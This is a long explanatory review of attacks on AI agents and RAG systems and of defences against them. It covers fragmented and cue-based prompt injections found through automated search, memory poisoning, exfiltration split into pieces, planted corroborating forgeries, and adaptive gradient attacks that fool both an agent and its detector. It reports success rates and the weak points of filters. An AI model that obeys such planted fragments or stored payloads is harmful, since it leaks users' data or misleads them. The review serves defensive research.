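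| Surrounding text | Whole request | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

When Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same ways, the open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95–100% of them, so confusion doesn't explain the drop. With four fragments and 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, it reconstructed every harmless request and fulfilled 60% of the harmful ones. It could evidently combine the pieces, but often failed to apply the judgement it used on plain requests.

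Models differed widely. With two fragments in the longest context, GPT-5.2 was safe 82% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2%. More reasoning before the answer also helped. In the longest context, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 12% of cases at its low reasoning setting, 40% at medium and 63% at high. GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests that models using less reasoning more often fail to recognise the combined fragments as harmful. This happened in 72.7% of its responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. A whole-context filter that uses little reasoning to save time and money is therefore likely to miss many attacks that more reasoning would catch, though some would get through even with more reasoning.

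Extra safety training made a small reasoning model safer on split requests, but it also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Fu and colleagues tested SafePATH, a safety-trained version of the model, which responded safely to 82.3% of the split requests, compared with 34.2% for the original. On a separate set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2%.

These were jailbreaks, so the models were deciding whether to provide dangerous information, which an indirect injection needn't ask for. The user had also asked the model to combine the facts, whereas an attacker who plants fragments in Maya's mailbox has to get her agent to combine them when she has asked for something else. The success rates therefore carry over to agents less readily than the results on reconstruction.

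### Two fragments, a cue and filler text

In *Divide and Inject* (September 2026), Lee, Wei and colleagues describe an attack that places two fragments in content the agent will retrieve through its tools. The fragments share a label so that the agent can match them up. A reconstruction cue tells the agent to find the labelled fragments, combine them and do what they say, but the cue may not contain the action, the target, the tool or the data. A long stretch of filler text surrounds the fragments, and the cue comes at the end of it.

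The researchers found that a fixed version of the attack seldom worked, so they let a program revise it against the agent. The search runs as follows:

1. A language model writes a first version and eight variants, which makes nine candidates.
2. The program runs the target agent on each candidate and records its tool calls and what they changed.
3. A judge model decides whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. If it didn't, the judge scores its progress from 1 to 9 and explains in words what went wrong.
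4. Another model reads four earlier candidates with their scores and explanations, and writes six new ones. It may change the fragments and the cue, while the filler and the positions stay the same.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 rounds. It stops early if a candidate succeeds or if eight rounds pass without improvement.

A search therefore runs the target at most 9 + (20 × 6) = 129 times. The graded score separates an agent that ignored the fragments from one that picked the right tool but the wrong recipient, while a pass/fail score would count both as failures. The search also keeps varied candidates, sorted by length and by distance from the first version, to avoid narrowing to one wording too early.

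Lee and colleagues tested seven models as agents handling email, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and Slack (a workplace messaging service). Each setting had three ordinary user tasks, and each task was paired with nine attack goals, giving 81 cases per model. The goals were split evenly between stealing data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting things. For comparison, they ran the same search with the malicious instruction written out in full and no filler. They also tried fragments in filler without any search, following the method of Fu and colleagues. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack reached its goal. The searched fragments were tested with 8,000 tokens of filler.

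| Model | Whole instruction, with search | Fragments, no search | Fragments, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 3.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 4.9% | 71.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 3.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 13.6% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 7.4% | 72.8% |
| Average | 32.8% | 5.1% | 61.4% |

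Splitting the instruction nearly doubled the average success rate, but only when combined with the search. The 5.1% shows that the earlier jailbreak is much less effective when the request to combine the pieces comes from tool output rather than from the user.

The gain from splitting an instruction varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1 followed whole instructions about as readily as split ones, while Qwen resisted nearly all whole instructions but obeyed split ones in 71.6% of cases. Qwen may have learned to recognise a complete injection but not the same request in pieces. GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, resisted both. Split instructions succeeded in only seven of its 81 cases, all in email, and doubling the filler raised the count to 12. Lee and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini model, so it isn't clear whether Luna is an exception or whether newer models are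 generally better defended.

TAP, another automated search, reached 84.0% on Ministral, more than fragments achieved with any amount of filler, and equalled their best result on GPT-4.1. Fragments beat whole instructions by a wide margin in email (69.8% against 31.7%) and Slack (55.0% against 15.9%), and by a modest one on GitHub (59.3% against 50.8%).

The percentages count a case as a success if any of up to 129 attempts worked. Even an attack that works 2% of the time would usually succeed at least once in that many tries, so a finished attack could be quite unreliable and still count. The comparison between methods is fair because each had the same number of attempts. When the researchers repeated the searches on four models, the fragments did better every time. But they don't report how often a finished attack works again when someone replays it unchanged. That figure would matter more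 than the 61.4% to an attacker who practises on a copy of Maya's agent and then sends her the result.

The agents completed the user's own task in 49.4% of cases under attack. There is no figure for the same tasks without an attack, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the attack caused. A user who doesn't receive the summary they asked for might at least investigate.

### What the filler does

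Lee and colleagues reran the search in four conditions to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of length. They used the four models on which fragments had gained most.

| Instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Without filler, the fragments failed in all 324 cases, even though the search revised them each time. Adding filler raised the success rate to 75.3%. That rate is high partly because of how the researchers chose the models, but their choice can't explain the increase from zero.

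Nobody has explained the zero result. A short message containing two labelled fragments and a request to combine them may look like a trick, while the same parts may look less odd in a long document. Position may also matter. The cue always came last, after the filler, but Lee and colleagues don't say where in the filler they put the whole instruction. Models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long text, so a whole instruction placed there would have been at a disadvantage. In the jailbreak experiments of Fu and colleagues, however, fragments without any surrounding text worked in 40–48% of attempts. Injected text lacks the user's authority, which probably explains part of the difference.

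The attack works nearly as well in an email of ordinary length as in a very long one. The average success rate across all seven models was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words, the length of an ordinary newsletter. Blocking very long messages from strangers would remove little of the risk.

The researchers also took attacks that had worked and replaced one or both fragments with neutral text. The cue alone never succeeded, which confirms that it didn't carry the goal. The cue with a single fragment usually failed too, but it succeeded in as many as 29.3% of replays, with Gemma's email agent and the second fragment. When it succeeded, the one fragment evidently held enough for the agent to guess the rest. Some of the attacks were therefore not divided as thoroughly as the definition requires,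 and a filter reading the right fragment might have found signs of an attack.

### Would a filter have caught it?

Lee and colleagues did not put a classifier, judge or other filter between the content and the agent in the main or appendix experiments. They leave stronger defences to future work. Their success rates measure how often agents obey fragments, and the idea that fragments evade deployed filters is an inference from how those filters work.

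The inference is weakest for the main experiment's result, because both fragments and the cue were in the same piece of retrieved content. A filter that scores one email at a time would therefore have received the complete attack. It would still have had to infer the combined instruction, but without searching through pairs of emails.

A further experiment is closer to Maya's two emails. The researchers put the fragments in separate tool outputs, divided the filler among those outputs and placed the cue in the last one. Average success was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000. The attack had extra help, because each fragment appeared three times in its output and the first output began with a primer, a short text encouraging the agent to remember related information and combine it later. The experiment shows that an agent can connect fragments from different outputs,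 but not how much the separation itself lowers the success rate.

The change affected individual models very differently. With 8,000 tokens of filler, Qwen's rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7% when the fragments were in separate outputs, and Gemma's fell from 91.4% to 37.0%, but Ministral's rose from 61.7% to 85.2%. No attempt succeeded against Luna at either length. A developer can't predict from the single-document result how an agent will handle the same attack split across several documents.

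The cue might also reveal the attack. The search rewarded cues for making progress with the agent and did not penalise them for being conspicuous. The model that rewrote the cues was instructed to make them stand out from the filler and sound obligatory, and a classifier can learn to recognise those qualities. Because the cue never mentions the goal, much the same cue would work for adding a stray word or leaking a report. A detector that recognised this type of text could therefore catch many different attacks without identifying their goals.

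Whether that is practical depends on how many honest documents look similar. Contracts, recipes and assembly manuals all contain instructions to find numbered items elsewhere and apply them together. An attacker could also include the filter's score in the search and look for cues that pass the filter. The marmalade example has no separate cue, because the style note refers to the word of the week the way real notes refer to other documents. Lee and colleagues illustrate one revision that moves in this direction, which turns two fragments of a command into plain statements about a report and its recipient, though a cue still connects them. Nobody has measured how well attacks work without any cue.

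### Security logs and teams of agents

Splitting an injection into fragments is useful where an attacker can write only a little at a time, as in security logs, which record logins, requests and errors. Companies have begun to give batches of log entries to language models and ask for a summary or a recommended response. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains that these entries include names and addresses that intruders typed, so an intruder can write part of the model's input. The paper's tests used whole injections rather than fragments on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and summaries were considerably easier to manipulate than classifications or recommended fixes.

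Karanjai and colleagues (2026) split injections across several log entries and relied on the model to connect them. The technique is called Context Stitching, according to Lee and colleagues, who describe this work. Filters that delete suspicious text are especially unsuitable for logs, because suspicious entries are the evidence the analyst wants the model to examine.

Attackers can also scatter the pieces through one document. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, includes a strategy called fragmented injection, in which the pieces look like reference or formatting notes. A filter that reads the whole document receives every piece, so this is an easier test than dividing the pieces between senders.

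The attack is harder to defend against when it involves several agents. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues describe "compositional fragment traps" in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey of ways to attack agents through the content they read. The attacker spreads pieces over web pages, emails, PDFs and calendar notes, and different agents read them. Suppose one agent handles Maya's email, another reads her calendar, and a third writes her morning briefing from their reports. The word of the week arrives by email and the rule about summaries is in a calendar invitation. Neither reading agent has both pieces, so a filter on either one can't connect them. The briefing agent receives both, but in reports from other agents working for Maya, which it has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

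Franklin and colleagues call this trap "currently more hypothetical" and support it with research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. Some backdoors activate only when several keys are all present, and these can be in different parts of a prompt or different turns of a conversation. This evidence is fairly indirect because the attacker in those experiments had tampered with the model beforehand. The separate-output experiment by Lee and colleagues is more relevant because it used untampered models, but a single agent read everything. A test with a team of agents, each behind its own filter, would provide better evidence than either.

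### Pieces that arrive weeks apart

Many agents keep a memory of notes that carry over between sessions, which lets an attacker separate the pieces in time as well as in place. Suppose an email in March mentions that Maya likes her summaries to end with the word of the week, and her agent saves this as a preference. In April, a newsletter supplies the word. A filter that scans the whole context in March finds only the first half of the attack. By the time the second half arrives in April, the first is stored as one of the agent's own notes about Maya.

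The agent may also save the preference in its own words without recording that it came from a stranger's email. In a later session, it then has no way to distinguish the preference from something Maya said. Checking for combinations also becomes more work, since 1,000 stored notes and 20 new emails form 20,000 note-email pairs.

Franklin and colleagues describe a general technique they call latent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants data that seems harmless and becomes harmful only when the agent retrieves it in a particular later situation. They cite one attack on agents' memories that succeeded more than 80% of the time and left ordinary behaviour largely unaffected. Another attack needed no direct access to the memory because the attacker used a series of crafted interactions to get the agent to store the malicious records itself.

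*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for a related two-stage attack. In the first stage, the agent reads a planted email and silently stores its payload. In the second, the user starts a conversation about money, health, law, tax or identity, and the stored payload leads the agent to send the user's personal information to the attacker. Any number of unrelated, harmless sessions may separate the stages, according to *PerMIT* (2026), which uses the benchmark and proposes a way to protect agent memory. The payload stays active until someone removes it. If the agent searches its memory by similarity of meaning, the user may have no readable record to inspect.

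The payload in this attack is a whole instruction, so it isn't a fragmented injection as defined above, and a good filter could catch it when the email arrives. The delay separates the instruction from the private information that makes it damaging, so a check for immediate effects would miss it. A developer who tests an email by letting the agent read it and watching for strange tool calls would see nothing wrong, because the payload triggers only in a conversation about tax. The attacker also doesn't have to guess when Maya will mention something valuable.

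Lee and colleagues used the search method from Trojan Hippo for their whole-instruction comparison and named that condition after it. The condition's average success rate of 32.8% is for ordinary injections in tool output, not for attacks on memory.

Other attacks unfold over many exchanges. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Its attacks include memory poisoning, gradual drift in an agent's objective and chains of tool calls. Agents were highly susceptible, and defences designed for single exchanges didn't reliably protect them. The combination problem would lead one to expect this, because a check that starts afresh with each message can't detect a change that is small at every step. But objective drift needn't involve any hidden instruction, so the benchmark tests a wider weakness than failure to piece together fragments.

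### Data that leaves in pieces

An attacker can divide what the agent sends out as well as what it reads. Developers often check outgoing messages and web requests for private information by looking for patterns such as card numbers or for long passages copied from the user's files. If the injected instructions make the agent spread the information over many small requests, each may contain too little to match. For example, a rule that blocks any request containing "marmalade" won't block several requests that each contain a few of its letters.

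As before, every part is under the threshold and the whole is above it. This case is somewhat easier to defend against, though, because the requests come from the agent's own tools, in a known order and with a known destination. A developer can check a running total of everything an agent has sent to one address during a task, which takes one comparison per request and no search through combinations. An attacker can evade this check by using several addresses or by waiting for another session, when the total resets. Keeping one total per user across all destinations and sessions prevents both, but that total also includes all of the agent's legitimate traffic, where a few stray letters are very hard to find.

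## What happens when planted sources back one another up?

Corroborating documents are a form of colluding content in which several items assert the same falsehood. Each document is a complete attack on its own, unlike the pieces of a fragmented injection, and the others make it more convincing. None of them contains an instruction. The attacker changes the agent's evidence but not its task, so an agent that compares its sources finds that they agree.

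### Three pages about a bakery

Suppose Maya asks her agent which day a local bakery is closed. The bakery closes on Mondays, but an attacker has published a business listing, a review and a neighbourhood guide that all list Tuesday instead. The agent finds all three and the bakery's own page, counts three sources against one, and answers "Tuesday".

Counting how many sources agree is reasonable when the sources are independent. If each of three pages has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong only one time in 1,000. If one person wrote all three from the same belief, the chance is still 10%, so the second and third pages add no evidence. The agent usually can't tell from the text whether the pages are independent.

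Prompt injection filters are of little use here because a page of opening hours contains no instruction for a classifier to detect, and a judge would find the agent doing exactly what Maya asked. Recognising that the hours are false requires knowledge of the bakery, so most detectors look instead for traces of how the attacker produced the documents.

### Getting found and getting believed

Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched by a search step. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an attack. The search step must return the planted text for the target question, and the text must then mislead the model strongly enough to override what it learned in training.

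The search step typically uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question's list with each stored passage's list and returns the *k* closest passages, often five or ten. A planted passage meets the retrieval condition if fewer than *k* other passages are closer to the question.

Getting planted text retrieved can be a serious obstacle. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted ordinary injected instructions in 11 standard document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved them. They then added a short prefix, as few as ten tokens, which a program had tuned to bring the text closer to the question. This made retrieval almost certain and cost as little as $0.21 per target question. A planted falsehood probably needs less help than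 an instruction, because a page about the bakery's hours is already on the right topic.

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, combined the target question with text supporting the false answer in each planted document, so that the documents would be retrieved for that question. Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a reported success rate of 97% with five planted documents per question. That test counted any answer containing the attacker's string, which would include an answer that mentioned the falsehood to reject it. When Qian planted one document per question and had a model judge whether the answer endorsed the falsehood, PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time.

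### CamoDocs: forgeries that don't cluster

Copying the question makes PoisonedRAG's documents easy to detect. Honest documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can remove every document that does. The copies also give the planted documents very similar embeddings. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, looks for unusually tight clusters of embeddings and also removes documents that conflict with the model's existing knowledge.

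Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, designed an attack without these traces. It makes ten documents for each question:

1. A language model writes some drafts that support the true answer and others that support the false one.
2. A program cuts the drafts into pieces and pairs each honest piece with a false one.
3. The program replaces words in the honest pieces with others that move the documents' embeddings apart. A small language model rejects the replacements that damage readability most.
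4. The program joins each pair into one document.

Jung and colleagues tested the attack against seven defences, including TrustRAG and a query detector that removes documents containing the question. For each of three standard question sets, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of questions that the model Llama 3.1 8B answered with the attacker's falsehood.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, average over seven defences | CamoDocs, average over seven defences | PoisonedRAG, query detector only | CamoDocs, query detector only |
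|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.9% | 60.8% | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| Natural Questions | 41.9% | 31.6% | 7.1% | 40.4% |
| MS MARCO | 42.9% | 24.7% | 11.8% | 27.7% |

CamoDocs gets past the query detector much more often, but its average success rate is higher on only one of the three datasets. The pattern is the same for the other two models in the main test. When the researchers added the question to CamoDocs documents, success against most defences rose but success against the query detector collapsed, so making the documents easier to retrieve also makes them easier to detect. On HotpotQA, the dataset most favourable to CamoDocs, its success rate averaged 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

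CamoDocs documents also read less naturally than the name suggests. One published example, after the readability step, describes a musician's "newer Skype album". Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so garbled writing scores high. CamoDocs documents average about 401 on the small model GPT-2, while ordinary passages in Qian's collection average 28, and 95% of those passages score below 49. A simple perplexity check would probably catch most CamoDocs documents, but none of the seven defences in the main comparison is one. Jung and colleagues had human annotators check whether attacks had succeeded, but not whether the documents looked suspicious.

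TrustRAG was the most effective defence, holding CamoDocs to 29.1% on HotpotQA with Llama, but it can greatly reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can answer only from the documents supplied. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model managed with no documents at all. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer many questions without the documents, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. Honest documents about the same event tend to resemble one another, which may be why TrustRAG, which treats similarity as a sign of an attack, removes so many of them. A developer who tested TrustRAG only on familiar questions would greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

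### SilentRetrieval: forgeries that read well

Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, aims at fluency and uses only one document per question, so it involves no corroboration, but an attacker could use the same method to write several. The program starts with the real passage that ranks highest for the question and adjusts its wording, rejecting any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence asserting the false answer in the passage's style. Without the earlier adjustments, the added sentence would lower the passage's ranking.

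On Natural Questions, the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and Llama 2 7B's answers supported the false answer for 57.5%. The rates for three other models from the same period were between 48.6% and 54.2%. Qian didn't test any recent commercial model. With a version of the document that left out the false sentence, the rate was still 21.3%, so the planted claim may account for only part of the 57.5%.

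A perplexity check caught 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents, compared with 94.2% for Joint-GCG, an attack with a slightly higher success rate. Two learned detectors caught 31.6% and 34.2%. Qian also asked ten people with experience in language research to rate how suspicious 600 documents seemed, 150 of each kind.

| Documents | Share flagged by people |
|---|---|
| Honest | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 14.7% |
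| PoisonedRAG | 56.7% |
| An earlier attack with no fluency control | 83.3% |

People flagged SilentRetrieval's documents twice as often as honest ones, roughly 22 documents against 11. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064), but Qian cautions that the study can't show that people are unable to tell the two kinds apart. A reviewer who investigated every flagged document would miss about 85% of the forgeries.

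A larger collection weakens the attack. When Qian increased the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions for which the forgery reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. The success rate fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%, probably because retrieved forgeries had more competition from genuine passages. The attack also tended to fail on well-established facts such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its own knowledge.

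A detector can examine how retrieved documents affect a model instead of examining the documents. In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) had a model summarise sets of retrieved documents and tested whether the summary, or the model's uncertainty while writing it, was a statistical outlier compared with results from clean sets. A defender can use the method without knowing which question the attacker is targeting. It missed 486 of 2,496 sets containing PoisonedRAG documents (19.5%). Levi calls the study preliminary and didn't properly measure false positives, so the detection rate is hard to interpret.

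### Search agents that stop searching

The systems above search once and answer. An agent can search again, which should give it a chance to discover a forgery. Salesforce tested this in *Poisoning the Well*, using two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as search agents. Salesforce has an interest in the results, since it sells agents and promotes its protective "trust layer" in the same article.

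The researchers used 641 difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires several searches per question. When they forced a planted document into the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, and accuracy fell from just over 20% to nearly zero. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence. Once they had found an answer, they looked for support for it, and often reported it confidently even when they found none.

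A more realistic test mixed the planted documents with over 100,000 clean ones. One document written to match all the details of the question succeeded 22.9% of the time against the larger model, whose accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The researchers then tried three less specific documents, each supporting the false answer with a different fact from the question. These succeeded 18.5% of the time, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. The questions were hard enough that the agents usually failed even without an attack, so they knew little that could contradict the false answer. The success rates might well be lower for easier questions.

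### When the defender knows the attacker's methods

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent against an attacker that could adapt. A program kept a pool of up to ten written strategies for forging documents and revised them over three rounds, using records of what had worked. In each test, the attacker chose a strategy and wrote one forged document for the question. The document was ranked against real web pages for a place in the top five results. The agent's system prompt could include descriptions of the attacker's strategies as a warning.

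The researchers measured lost accuracy separately from adopted falsehoods. An agent adopts a falsehood when it uses the forged document as evidence. It is paralysed when it notices a contradiction between the forgery and the real pages, can't resolve it, and declines to answer. An answer counts towards accuracy only if it is correct and its reasoning shows neither problem. The table gives results for 100 HotpotQA questions in round one, with no warning, and in round three, with a description of the current strategies.

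| Model | Correct, no attack | No warning: correct | No warning: adopted | No warning: paralysed | Warned: correct | Warned: adopted | Warned: paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% | 48% | 23% | 42% | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% | 20% | 59% | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% | 24% | 65% | 13% | 11% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% | 8% | 29% | 38% | 3% | 45% |
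| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% | 12% | 57% | 82% | 2% | 12% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from paralysis. Without a warning, DeepSeek lost 77 percentage points but adopted the falsehood in only 24% of cases. If Maya's agent tells her it can't determine the closing day, she is worse off than before the attack, but she won't turn up on the wrong day. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to suppress an answer, but one who wants people to believe a particular falsehood would have done better with AuthChain, an older attack in the same test. Without a warning, all five models adopted AuthChain's falsehoods more often than the newer attack's, in 28% to 58% of cases. When the program revised its strategies, it counted paralysis and adoption as equally good results, so nothing steered it towards adoption.

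On HotpotQA, GLM-5.1 recovered almost completely when the researchers warned it about the attacker's strategies. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 82% in round one and was also 82% at the end of round three. The warning helped it less on the other two question sets, where its round-one accuracy rose from 9% to 57% and from 16% to 49%, compared with 74% and 82% without an attack. The other models gained little or nothing on HotpotQA. Knowing how an attacker works evidently helps some models much more than others, and real defenders seldom have a full list of the methods in use.

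The attacker and defender both changed between rounds, so the table can't show whether the attacker improved. When Wang and colleagues kept the defender's knowledge fixed, accuracy fell from round one to round three in all seven combinations of model and question set they tried. For Qwen3-Max on HotpotQA, it fell from 25% to 15%.

The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and told the agents to answer strictly from what they retrieved, and both choices probably increased the damage. Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without search, far more than under attack, even allowing for the stricter definition of accuracy in the attack tests. An agent allowed to use its own knowledge might have resolved more of the contradictions.

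### Is one good forgery better than ten?

Wang and colleagues argue that planting many documents is a weakness because it creates a conspicuous pattern that an agent can easily filter out through repeated checks. Their strategy pool shifted toward using a single document. One early strategy used several documents to create a false consensus and another document to dismiss the claim as a misconception, in the hope of making the agent give up. Later versions dropped the contradiction, and by round two a single authoritative-looking document with subtle errors had replaced these sets. But the tests inserted only one forged document per question, so the researchers never compared one forgery with several.

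Jung and colleagues tested CorruptRAG, an older attack that plants one short document per question, against the TrustRAG defence. When they planted ten documents per question instead, the attack's success rate fell from 30.0% to 8.3%, because the near-identical documents formed a cluster. Extra documents therefore hurt an attacker if they resemble one another and the defence looks for resemblance, but an attacker needs many documents to beat a defence that counts votes.

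### Answering from each passage separately

Vote-counting defences use a method called isolate-then-aggregate. The program gives the model each retrieved passage separately, collects one answer per passage, and combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. Xiang and colleagues introduced this method for RAG, under the name RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024).

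Suppose the search for the bakery's closing day returns ten passages, and the program accepts an answer only if more than half of them, at least six, support it. Otherwise it reports that it has no reliable answer.

| Planted passages | Honest passages giving Monday | Votes for Monday | Votes for Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 7 | 3 | Monday |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | No answer |
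| 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 | Tuesday |

Three planted passages can't make the system answer "Tuesday," however persuasive they are, but they may still prevent an answer if some honest passages don't mention the closing day. With six, the system answers "Tuesday" even though every honest passage is right. The rule that protected Maya now produces a false answer that most sources appear to support.

RobustRAG has to combine free-text answers, which is harder than counting short ones such as weekdays. One version extracts keywords from the answers the model gives for each passage separately, keeps the keywords that occur often, and asks the model to write a final answer from them. The other version has the model predict each next token from each passage separately, then combines the predictions. For certain questions, the developer can prove that the final answer will be good enough whatever the planted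 passages contain, as long as their number stays within a set limit.

This limit applies to the passages retrieved, not to the whole collection. In the CamoDocs tests, planted documents made up less than 0.04% of each collection, but Jung and colleagues report that they filled enough of the top results to break RobustRAG's assumption that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious. Against RobustRAG with Llama on HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded 53.1% of the time, and PoisonedRAG did about as well.

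The vote also counts each passage as a separate source. Six pages by one author get six votes, and so do six honest websites that copied the same mistake. A developer could allow only one vote per website, which would stop an attacker from filling the results from a single site. But the attacker could register more sites, and the program would need to know who controlled each one to count only independent sources.

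Later defences change how the answers are combined, but they still depend on a limit to how much of the retrieved material is corrupted. *ReliabilityRAG* gives more weight to documents from more reliable sources, which helps if the developer's reliability scores are hard to manipulate. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose internal representations in a separate model are outliers, and its guarantee explicitly assumes that most of the retrieved documents are honest. If most were planted, the honest ones could become the outliers.

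The guarantee also depends on the honest passages containing the answer. Qian tested a simple version of isolation with majority voting against SilentRetrieval, which plants only one document per question. The attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. One planted passage can't outvote four honest ones that agree, so in many of the attacks that still succeeded, the honest passages presumably disagreed or didn't contain the answer. Some of these cases may also be among the 21.3% that Qian recorded without any false sentence. Answering took five times as long as usual with five passages and ten times as long with ten.

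Isolation stops each vote from affecting the others, but the model still reads the planted text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) criticizes RobustRAG for this and proposes converting passages into structured claims before any agent acts on them. That should remove hidden instructions, but it probably does less against corroborating documents, since a planted statement such as "the bakery is closed on Tuesdays" is already a plain claim.

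The main drawback of isolating passages is that it can fail on questions that need several documents. Suppose Maya asks which day the bakery nearest her office is closed. One passage identifies the nearest bakery and another gives its hours, so no passage can answer the question alone. Collecting keywords may not help, because a rule that discards rare claims will remove a true fact that appears in only one passage along with a lone falsehood. *ReliabilityRAG* reports that earlier robust methods struggled with long answers, which also often draw on several sources.

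RobustRAG can group passages and have the model read each group together, but this weakens the protection. If the program divides ten passages into five random pairs, the two that Maya needs have only a one-in-nine chance of being paired. Three planted passages have a two-in-three chance of landing in three different pairs, and the guarantee has to count any pair containing one as lost. The attacker could then control three of the five votes with the same three passages that were outvoted when the model read each passage separately.

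## How do attackers find new attacks after the known ones are blocked?

Attackers mostly use trial and error, revising a payload against the target or a copy of it until it works. In two 2025 studies, researchers used these adaptive attacks to get past every defence they tested, including filters. It is less clear how many real attackers get enough practice to do the same.

### Propose, run, score, revise

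Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most of these attacks share:

1. Propose one or more candidate payloads.
2. Run each candidate against the target and score the result.
3. Keep the most promising candidates.
4. Use them and their scores to guide the next proposals.

Suppose a stranger wants the word "marmalade" in Maya's summary, and her filter blocks any email that scores 0.50 or more. The first email gives a plain instruction, scores 0.90 and is blocked. The second rewords the instruction as a note about office style and gets through with a score of 0.30, but the agent ignores it. The attacker now knows that this tone passes the filter but doesn't sway the agent, so the third email keeps the tone and ties the word more closely to the task of summarising. It scores 0.35, and the agent includes the word in the summary.

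Scoring is often the hardest step to automate, because an injection either works or doesn't. Chen, Zhang and Tramer note in *Learning to Inject* (2026) that randomly chosen text almost never makes an agent call the right tool with the right details. They therefore use a learned score that compares candidates, much as Lee and colleagues had a judge model grade progress.

A graded score can also mislead the program. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers was supposed to make a model print a certain phrase. It raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

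The main versions of the loop differ in how they produce candidates and how much access they need.

| Source of the candidates | Access needed | What guides the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient calculation | The target model's internal weights | How each change of wording would alter the model's output |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | The target's outputs, often for tens of thousands of queries | A numerical score, used to retrain the attacking model |
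| Language model running a search | The target's outputs, for tens or hundreds of queries per attack | Scores and written feedback on earlier attempts |
| Person | The target's outputs | Experience and judgement |

### Eight defences against gradients

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used the first method. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how small changes to the input would change the probability of a given output. The researchers left each malicious instruction as it was and added a string of tokens, *S*, before or after it. They then looked for the string that minimised

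*L*(attack) = −log *P*(target output | user's request, instruction and *S*).

The target output was the opening of a response that calls the attacker's tool. A lower loss means the agent is more likely to begin that way. The program repeatedly used the gradient to find replacements for tokens in *S* that were likely to lower the loss, which usually makes *S* look like gibberish.

A string tuned only to the agent may still set off a detector, so the researchers added a second loss, which falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless:

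*L*(joint) = *α* *L*(attack) + (1 − *α*) *L*(detect).

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to fooling the agent versus fooling the detector. When the two models split text into tokens differently, the program alternated between the two goals instead.

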